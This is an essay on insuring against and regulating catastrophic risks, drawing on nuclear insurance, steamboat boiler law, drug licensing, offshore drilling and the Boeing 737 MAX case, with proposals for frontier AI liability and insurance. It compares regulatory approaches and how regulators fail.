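When the US government first opened nuclear power to private companies, most electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, concentrated liability on them, and limited the total that victims could claim. Insurers pooled their money to cover each plant for $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

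Congress changed the scheme in 1975 so that the industry would replace most of the government's share. If an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, the owners of every reactor in the country have to contribute. By 2024 each plant carried $500 million of insurance, and owners could owe about $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion.

The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability*, a cap on liability does not limit the harm. The cap ensures that some money reaches victims quickly, but it leaves them or taxpayers to bear the rest of the cost. The cap has less effect on incentives if the operator is worth less than the capped amount, since the operator could not have paid more anyway.

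American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first $500 million of coverage, tries hard to tell good plants from bad. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge after a bad inspection. Its ratings broadly match the NRC's reports and INPO's private safety scores.

Insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The government's best-known estimate, from 1975, was one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth. But premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought an accident less likely than their premiums implied.

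Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, can charge its members more after a poor INPO rating. It covers the operators' own losses, such as a wrecked reactor or the cost of replacement electricity, and requires its members to belong to INPO. The higher premiums back the industry code with a financial penalty that does not depend on embarrassment in front of other executives. The public benefits too, since many of the precautions that protect a reactor also protect the people living near it. But NEIL is weaker evidence that a mutual would make its members pay for precautions that protect only the public.

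The 1975 reform also tested whether companies supervise one another when they share the cost of accidents. It exposed every operator to financial losses from an accident at any other plant. Yet, as Trout notes, operators did not create a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island.

### The sceptics' evidence from cyber insurance

Sceptics see cyber insurance, which covers companies against hacking and computer failures, as a warning. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2022) found that insurers often send a hacked client to a lawyer, who then hires the technical investigators, which helps keep the findings out of court. Lawyers sometimes tell the investigators not to write a report, so neither the client nor the insurer learns how to prevent the next attack. This arrangement saves the insurer money on lawsuits but may not make the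 client's computers any safer.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims across the American market that year came to only about 32 percent of premiums. Some insurers also refuse to cover clients that don't use basic protections, such as a second login step. But an insurer can profit from a thousand clients without knowing which are careful, and Trout concedes that the totals are weak evidence of how well insurers judge individual companies. Insurers also limited their losses by excluding many kinds of catastrophe.

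### Proposals for frontier AI

Most business insurance policies exclude or tightly limit cover for the disasters people fear most from AI, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes that the government require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because the parent would be insuring itself.

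Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout expects that insurers would probably offer no cover above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers did not. Trout argues that a broader requirement with lower limits would achieve much less, because insurers would collect premiums and wait to learn about the risk from losses.

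Trout examined the developers' finances in mid-2025 and found that a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt several of the start-ups, although Google and Microsoft could pay it. Trout expected the start-ups' finances to change quickly and thought these companies might end up either very judgment-proof or not at all. For the richest developers, being judgment-proof matters mainly in disasters that cause far more than $20 billion in damage.

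Trout's case for insurance rests more on competition and overoptimism among developers. They are racing for customers, and the fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer has no stake in winning that race and would lose money if it also underestimated the danger.

Benjamin Gil Friedman (2025) proposes shared liability instead. If an AI company caused a disaster and could not pay for all of it, the other leading companies would have to pay the rest. This would give them a reason to watch one another, but American reactor owners had a similar reason after 1975 and did little until an accident happened. Trout thinks regular premiums paid in advance would work better. Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting AI companies' liability in return for rigorous safety documentation. The limit might persuade companies to join, but it would also reduce what they stood to lose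 from the largest disasters.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) object that insurers will find it very hard to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout accepts this but argues that regulators would face the same difficulty, and that insurers could still require precautions or charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Charging by scale might slow a reckless expansion, but a developer that spent heavily on safety would get no discount for it.

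Insurers also can't price a danger they haven't thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra cost. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. This might help, but it could not guarantee that they would find the worst one.

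The hardest objection to answer is that some disasters are too large for any insurer. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover. An insurer with a $2 billion policy loses the same $2 billion whether the disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has its own version of the judgment-proof problem. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $2 million a year to the insurer.

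Trout hopes that precautions against insurable disasters would also make larger ones less likely. This is plausible when both kinds of disaster could start in the same way, for example with a stolen model, but some precautions will matter only for the largest disasters. Trout has also proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk. Officials would have to estimate that risk without any record of past losses, and they would need inspectors to determine which developers deserved lower premiums.

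## How binding rules work: steamboats, medicines and oil platforms

Inspectors who can judge a company's safety well enough to price its insurance can also check whether it obeys a rule. A binding rule needs a standard that companies must meet, a way to detect breaches, and a penalty for them. For the worst hazards, governments often also require a licence.

### Punishing the lapse, not the accident

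Take again the judgment-proof company that would not spend $50 million a year on a precaution against a $20 billion disaster. A regulator can fine the company for skipping the precaution, whether or not anything goes wrong. If inspectors have a yearly chance p of discovering the lapse, and the fine is F, the company complies when

c < p × F

If inspectors catch the lapse half the time, a fine of just over $100 million is enough, and the company can pay it. A regulator can therefore control a judgment-proof firm, as long as officials know which precaution to require and can see whether the firm has taken it.

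Fines still leave the public exposed until an inspector finds the problem. Licensing deals with this by shifting the burden of proof to the seller, who has to show that a product is safe before selling it. Otherwise, the authority has to show that the product is dangerous before it can stop the sale. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe, because without licensing it stays on the market.

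Suppose 30 new products are doubtful, and 6 of them are in fact dangerous. A licensing authority keeps all 30 off the market until their makers produce better evidence. The public escapes the harm from the 6 but goes without the 24 good ones for a while. If h is the harm a dangerous product would do before anyone could withdraw it, and b is the benefit lost by delaying a good one, licensing is worthwhile when 6h > 24b, or

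h > 4b

For a leaky kettle, h is small because customers complain within days and the shop takes it back. It can be very large for a drug that damages unborn children, because withdrawing the drug does not undo the damage.

Apart from an outright ban, only a licensing requirement legally stops an activity while its safety is still in doubt. In *Developing Danger*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith finds the case for licensing strongest where a failure would "substantially, irreversibly, and noncompensably imperil the safety of nonusers". Licensing also makes part of the inspector's job easier, because checking that a boat has a certificate takes far less expertise than checking that its boiler is sound.

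### Steamboats and inspectors for hire

Steamboat travel was the first American industry that Congress regulated in detail. Boilers had been bursting since at least 1816, and people disagreed about why. In 1830 an explosion aboard the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in the boiler turned into hydrogen and exploded. They also gave Congress a draft law.

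Congress passed a much weaker law in July 1838, three months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have hulls inspected every year and boilers every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the owner paid each one $5 per inspection. Inspectors had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not define soundness or require any test.

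According to Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, the judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Inspectors competed for the $5 fees, and a captain whose boat passed through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector. To prevent similar problems among auditors of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

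The 1838 law otherwise relied on courts. If a boiler burst, the court presumed negligence unless the owner disproved it, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. But juries were reluctant to convict. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first decade and won nine, and the authorities cancelled all or part of the penalty for six of those convicted. Injured passengers rarely sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Edmund Burke, the federal Commissioner of Patents, heard in 1848 that the presumption of negligence had driven many respectable owners out of the business and left it in "hands less responsible".

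Burke nevertheless recommended tougher liability and hoped insurers would impose stricter safety requirements. By then, insurers had largely stopped covering losses from boiler explosions, according to a historian Mashaw cites.

### What changed in 1852

Congress chose a different approach. In the amending act of August 1852, it filled in the parts that the earlier law had lacked:

| Part of the rule | 1838 law | 1852 law |
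|---|---|---|
| Standard for boilers | The inspector's opinion | Stamped wrought-iron plates of a set thickness; a maximum pressure; a yearly test above that pressure |
| Detection | Part-time inspectors, paid by the owner for each visit | Inspectors on government salaries, who could also board between yearly inspections |
| Sanction | Fines, damages and manslaughter charges | Loss of the certificate or of a crew member's licence, as well as fines and prison |
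| Permission beforehand | A certificate that was easy to buy | A sworn certificate for each passenger steamer; yearly licences for engineers and pilots |

The pressure test was the most important technical change. Inspectors pumped cold water into the boiler until the pressure was well above the working limit. A standard new high-pressure boiler could run at up to 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test. A weak boiler would fail during the test, when it held only cold water and could do little damage.

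Congress also stopped owners from avoiding one district's decisions by going to another. Inspectors could not cancel repairs that another district had ordered, or license an engineer whom another district had rejected as unfit. Anyone refused a certificate or licence got written reasons and could appeal to a supervising inspector. The nine supervising inspectors met as a board and filled gaps in the law, for example by requiring a notice in every cabin that explained where the life preservers were and how to use them.

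According to government figures that Mashaw quotes, 1,571 people died on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. The earlier number came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s, they reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if we halve the 1,571 to allow for this, deaths fell by about 60 percent while traffic was growing.

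Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, used better records of explosions and estimated how far passengers and crew travelled. Their yearly rates imply these totals for deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers:

| Years | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 437 | 220 |
| 1843–47 | 403 | 75 |
| 1848–52 | 899 | 106 |
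| 1853–57 | 232 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 346 | 42 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer long before anyone enforced a serious rule. The death rate fell by two thirds between the first two periods, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law. Boilermakers were learning by trial and error, and around 1850 many boats added a separate pump, called a "doctor", that kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened.

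The 1852 law clearly reduced explosions. In 1853 there were fewer than a quarter as many per mile as the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 the rate was still about 40 percent below the prediction, but the gap had narrowed because the predicted rate kept falling. Deaths fell partly because the period just before the law was unusually bad, and the death rate doubled again after 1857. The law seems to have brought forward improvements that would have come later, and it probably saved hundreds of lives. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the government did even more good by funding boiler research and spreading the results.

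The law exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853). Some owners of exempt steamers asked for inspections anyway, so they evidently thought a certificate was worth having. People could also ignore a certificate's terms. The *Sultana* had permission to carry 376 passengers, but it had more than 2,200 people aboard, most of them soldiers returning from the Civil War, when it exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865, killing over 1,500.

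### From an engineers' code to state law

Congress did not regulate boilers on land. More than 2,000 of them exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In March 1905 an old boiler shot up through three floors of a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. Massachusetts then appointed a board to write boiler rules and published them in 1908.

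Each state could now write different rules, which was awkward for manufacturers who sold across the country. In 1911 ASME set up a committee to write a single code, chaired by a former member of the Massachusetts board. Some manufacturers fought it. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, complained in 1914 of "propaganda for state control of boiler design". The code came out in 1915, and most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into their laws, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

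The code gave states a standard, but they still had to enforce it. In 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six colleagues from elsewhere founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which set common qualifications for inspectors. Myers described it as the enforcement body for ASME's code. Engineers wrote the details, and public officials could keep an unsafe boiler out of service. Responsible Care also had a detailed code, but no inspectors with that kind of power.

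Locomotives had their own federal inspectorate from the early 1910s. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, found that written sources from the period suggest its inspections sharply reduced defects through the 1920s.

### What a drug maker has to prove

A boiler can be tested with cold water in an afternoon, but learning what a medicine does may take trials on hundreds of patients. American law moved the burden of proof for medicines from the government to the manufacturer in two steps.

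A 1906 law barred manufacturers from selling adulterated medicines or putting false statements on the label, but it did not require them to test anything. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, smell and appearance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

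Selling a deadly medicine was not in itself illegal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. The company paid a fine of about $26,000, or roughly $250 for each death.

In 1938 Congress required drug makers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend, the company could start selling the drug. A slow or overworked agency would therefore let a drug through by default.

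Thalidomide tested this arrangement. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). The American company Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the doctor who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each incomplete application restarted the review period. She was still asking when the drug came off the German market in November 1961.

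The FDA counted 17 births affected by thalidomide in the United States. West Germany, which had a much smaller population and did not make companies prove a drug was safe before selling it, had thousands. Even those 17 births point to a gap in the 1938 law, which hardly restricted experiments. Merrell had given doctors more than two million tablets as "experimental" samples. Licensing also depends on how carefully officials review the application. Canada, too, required evidence before a new drug went on sale, but its officials accepted what the company sent, and more than a hundred Canadian children were born with damage from the drug.

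Public alarm over thalidomide helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Since then, companies have had to show, with evidence from controlled trials, that a new drug is effective as well as safe. They must also wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling the drug, and tell the agency before they start testing it on people.

| | What the company must show before selling | If the FDA does nothing |
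|---|---|---|
| 1906–1938 | Nothing | The drug stays on sale |
| 1938–1962 | That it is safe | The drug goes on sale after 60 days |
| Since 1962 | That it is safe and that it works | The drug stays off the market |

Americans escaped the thalidomide disaster mostly because of the 1938 law and Kelsey's stubbornness. Eguiluz and colleagues give the 1962 law too much credit when they write that it ensured such a disaster would not occur again. Its requirement to prove that drugs work would not have kept thalidomide out, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The 1962 law did close the gap for experiments and remove the deadline that favoured companies.

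Requiring proof of effectiveness also helped identify drugs that didn't work. The FDA reviewed drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, and found no adequate evidence that about 1,000 of some 3,400 products worked. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades, and neither their experience nor the manufacturers' concern for their reputations had removed the useless ones. But proof takes years to collect, and patients who need a good drug may die while they wait. This harm is b in the condition for licensing.

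### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea run by the American company Occidental. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and sealed the open pipe with a loosely fitted metal plate. The valve's paperwork was kept separately from the pump's, so the night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump when another one failed.

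The fire walls could resist flames but not an explosion. The pumps that should have sprayed the platform with seawater were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach them. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire, partly because their managers did not think they had the authority to stop. Many of the crew waited in the living quarters for instructions that never came, and died there from the smoke. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

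The Department of Energy regulated the platform. It had detailed rules on equipment, and one of its inspectors had visited the previous month. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections too superficial to test how well the company managed safety. An inspector could check each fire pump without asking what would happen if all of them were set to manual start when the gas exploded. The Department was responsible for offshore oil production as well as safety.

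Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted all of them. Responsibility for safety passed to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no stake in oil production. Under regulations made in 1992, each platform's operator has to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the platform is acceptably safe. The operator identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimates how likely each one is, and explains what will prevent it and how the crew would survive an accident. From November 1995, no platform could operate unless the HSE had accepted its safety case.

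"Acceptably safe" means that the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, a company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If the chemical company's cooling system cost $30 million a year and saved $20 million, it would fail the ordinary comparison, but a British inspector could still require it, because a cost 50% higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

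Like a drug application, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company also decides which questions to ask. Smith proposes a similar but more public system for new technologies such as automated vehicles. The developer would publish its case and would have to respond publicly to comments from outsiders and the regulator. The regulator would then decide whether the case was reasonable, and the developer would certify that the product matched it.

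No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters were very rare before 1988 too. A safety case also depends on the operator, who usually knows the machine best but may be the least inclined to look for faults in it. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, after fuel leaked near a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the accident, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A careful analysis would have found the danger.

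### Telling firms what to build, what to achieve or how to plan

Prescribed design, required outcomes and required management processes demand different kinds of knowledge from the regulator.

| Style | Example | What the regulator has to know | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | Boiler plates at least a quarter of an inch thick | Which design is safe, for every firm covered | The design is mistaken or becomes outdated |
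| Required outcome | A boiler must hold 165 pounds per square inch | How to measure the result before anyone gets hurt | Nobody can measure it, or firms meet the test but not its purpose |
| Required process | A safety case for an oil platform | Enough to spot what the operator has missed | The plan is only paperwork |

A prescribed design is the easiest requirement to inspect, but the regulator has to choose the right design. In 1838 Congress required steamboats to replace their hemp steering ropes with iron rods or chains, which would not burn. The boats became so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement five years later. The same law required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which in some circumstances may have caused the explosions it was meant to prevent. Even the 1852 law led to a dispute over a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced.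 Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology. The steamboat inspectors learned to avoid this mistake, and when they approved one device, they usually allowed any other that worked as well.

A rule that requires an outcome lets the firm choose how to achieve it, but such a rule is of little use against disasters as rare as a platform explosion, because officials could wait decades without learning whether the operator had complied.

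In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) recommend process rules mainly where the other two styles fail because firms differ too much for one design to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the result. They studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They conclude that process rules involve the regulator more deeply in the firm's business than the other styles do, although they may look like a lighter form of regulation. Officials have to intervene at several stages of production, and nobody has a clear definition of good management.

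The best evidence that process rules can work comes from laws on toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories review how they used these chemicals and write a plan to reduce them. The factories did not generally have to carry out the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere and found that those covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more. The difference faded after about six years, perhaps because the first plans had already found the cheap improvements. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state and federal pollution-prevention programmes, also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases.

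Responsible Care asked its members for similar planning but did not reduce their pollution. The obvious difference is that the state laws were compulsory, so reluctant factories had to look for savings too. But the comparison is loose, because the studies covered different factories and used different methods. The evidence also comes from a field where process rules are least necessary, since officials can measure toxic releases and could limit them directly. For platforms and reactors, where process rules matter more, accidents are too rare for a similar test. The United States relied mostly on detailed equipment rules offshore until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

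### Do people have to die first?

Every law described so far followed a disaster. If legislators act only after many people have died, binding rules are no better than liability at preventing the first catastrophe.

Disasters determined when these laws passed, but people had usually worked out the contents beforehand. The Franklin Institute's draft of the 1830s contained the technical provisions that Congress adopted in 1852. Congress began considering a stronger drug law in 1933, four years before the sulfanilamide deaths, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. When Piper Alpha exploded, Britain already required written safety reports from its most hazardous chemical plants on land. In each case somebody understood the danger well enough to write sensible rules, so earlier action was possible.

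A few governments have acted before a major disaster. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the US Department of Commerce licensed pilots, certified aircraft, set traffic rules and investigated accidents. Airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers that year, and no crash had killed large numbers of them. But stunt pilots in old military aircraft crashed often. Manufacturers and airlines lobbied for the law because they believed that the public would not fly, and investors would not lend, until the government had removed the worst pilots and machines. The law improved the industry's shared reputation and stopped careless operators from free-riding on it.

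Disaster played some part in the 1926 law. In September 1925 the US Navy's airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 of its crew, and the political row that followed led President Calvin Coolidge to appoint a board on aviation policy. Acting early also did not settle aviation regulation for good. Congress created a stronger agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people.

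Flying has since become much safer. Eguiluz and colleagues report that the chance of a fatal accident per departure was about 1 in 25,000 in the United States and Canada in 1959, compared with about 1 in 29 million recently in the United States and the European Union. They credit regulation, which surely helped, but so did jet engines, better navigation and the airlines' fear of losing passengers. As with steamboats, we can't assume that the law produced all of the improvement.

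Nuclear power is a clearer case of a licence that came first. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, but only with a federal licence, before any commercial reactor existed in the country. But the government had built the technology and already controlled it, and people had seen what an atomic bomb could do. In 1990 the European Community required official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism into the environment, although no such organism had caused a disaster. Many biologists think this law went too far, because it singled out a technique and so burdened harmless plants along with any dangerous ones.

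In all three cases, lawmakers acted while the industry was young and few companies had much to lose from a licence requirement. American steamboat owners had been in business for decades by 1838 and could complain to Congress about the cost of rules they already had to obey. American airline pilots had needed licences for two years by 1929, when the airlines carried more than 170,000 passengers.

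## How regulators fail

A licence protects the public only if the agency that grants it understands what it is approving and is willing to refuse. According to *Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a regulator that lacks information may introduce no rule, and one that relies on flawed information may introduce the wrong rule. Before a 2009 salmonella outbreak in the United States, for example, the rules let food producers test the same batch repeatedly until one test came back clean. If a test misses the bacteria one time in five, five tests of a contaminated batch have about a two in three chance of producing at least one clean result. The outbreak killed nine people and made 700 ill.

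Van der Heijden also warns that people often blame regulation for a disaster without asking what would have happened under different rules.

### Why an industry may control its regulator

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually win control of the agencies that regulate them. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 each a year in higher prices and brings ten firms an extra $20 million each. Every firm will pay lobbyists to keep the rule, but no customer will fight over $2. Stigler found that in the early 1930s American states tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries threatened the railways' business, and looser limits where many farmers owned lorries.

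Stigler expected firms to use regulation mainly to keep out competitors, and opponents of AI rules raise the same concern. With dangerous technologies, the greater worry is that firms will weaken the rules or their enforcement, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture". This can happen without bribery, because officials hear from companies every week but rarely from the public, and they depend on the companies for data.

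Officials may also have worked in the industry they regulate, or hope to work there later. In September 2026 the US Interior Department's inspector general cleared an official over agency work involving the official's former employer in the oil industry (Newhouse 2026, *Interior watchdog clears official over agency work*). The evidence on such moves is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left to defend companies had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers their skill.

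### Selling the leases and policing the rigs

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules on their rigs. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

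The agency first tried to make companies adopt a safety-management programme in 1991, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency*. Each company would have had to document how it managed hazards at all its facilities, including in work done by contractors. The industry opposed the requirement for nearly two decades, so the programme remained a voluntary code written by the industry's trade association.

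MMS also proposed collecting more data on accidents and near misses. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reports that the agency dropped the plan after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies failed to report many injuries. MMS's budget for leasing and regulation stagnated or shrank for twenty years as deepwater production boomed.

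On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk. Each had a safer alternative, and seven saved time. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal regulator of offshore drilling, had approved one of the nine, the decision to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor.

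Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) failed because elected politicians and much of the public wanted more drilling, although the failure looks like a clear case of capture. MMS officials testified at 41 congressional hearings between 1996 and 2009, not counting budget hearings. Only one of these gave serious attention to regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Barack Obama said that modern rigs generally don't cause spills. In early 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite priority by 15 percentage points, and a year later, after the spill, by 18 points.

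Carrigan also notes that the employees involved in the agency's best-known scandal did not inspect rigs. In 2008 investigators found that some MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees worked in a group of about 50 people who collected the government's royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, so the scandal is weak evidence that the safety inspectors were corrupt.

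Capture and public opinion are hard to separate, because the industry lobbied Congress as well as MMS. But they call for different remedies. Reorganising the agency can protect inspectors from pressure from colleagues who sell leases, but not from a Congress that wants more oil.

### What changed offshore, and what changed back

In October 2010 the government made the voluntary safety-management code compulsory. In 2013 it strengthened the rule by giving workers authority to stop dangerous work and requiring auditors to be more independent. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) judged the rule inadequate to prevent another disaster. Much like Responsible Care, the rule made companies have a system but did not require it to achieve much. Companies did not have to reduce risks to a set goal, such as the British requirement to make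 them as low as reasonably practicable. The regulator's own audits suggested that many companies were doing the minimum.

The government also split MMS. By late 2011, separate bureaus handled leasing and safety, and a third office collected the money. Carrigan found that this made little difference to how the staff worked together. He thinks the split was largely symbolic, though it may have helped avoid locking in policies that the public would soon stop supporting.

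The Trump administration has since reversed much of it. A July 2026 order combined the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Revenue collection stays in its own office (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum promised better coordination and the same safety standards. The offshore industry's association agreed that two overlapping agencies had caused delays (Associated Press, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026).

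All existing rules remain in force, but the new agency's first acting director was also the acting head of the leasing bureau (Mondaq, *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*). Democratic lawmakers have asked congressional auditors to investigate the merger, pointing out that the Interior Department has lost staff and that about 95 percent of offshore production now comes from deep water (EIN Presswire, *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*). In August the department proposed loosening its rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, the merger may not do much harm by itself, though the political pressure behind it could do more.

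### When the company certifies its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. Since 2009 a unit inside Boeing has organised this work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

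Boeing designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, to fly so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. But the new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A congressional committee and the Transportation Department's inspector general later worked out who had approved MCAS and what the FAA had known.

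| Decision | Who made it | What the FAA did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Let MCAS act at low speed and move the tail about four times as far (2016) | Boeing, whose own employees approved the safety assessment for the FAA | Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but key engineers and training officials did not |
| Let a single sensor trigger MCAS | Boeing | How much harm one faulty sensor could do after the 2016 change |
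| Leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | FAA training officials, at Boeing's request | That MCAS could now act soon after take-off |
| Assume that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds | Boeing, following FAA guidance | That a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 |

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS, Boeing's automated flight-control software. The pilots did not know the system existed, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA then told airlines how to respond to the fault. In December its analysts estimated that, without a permanent fix, the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar fault, killing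 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

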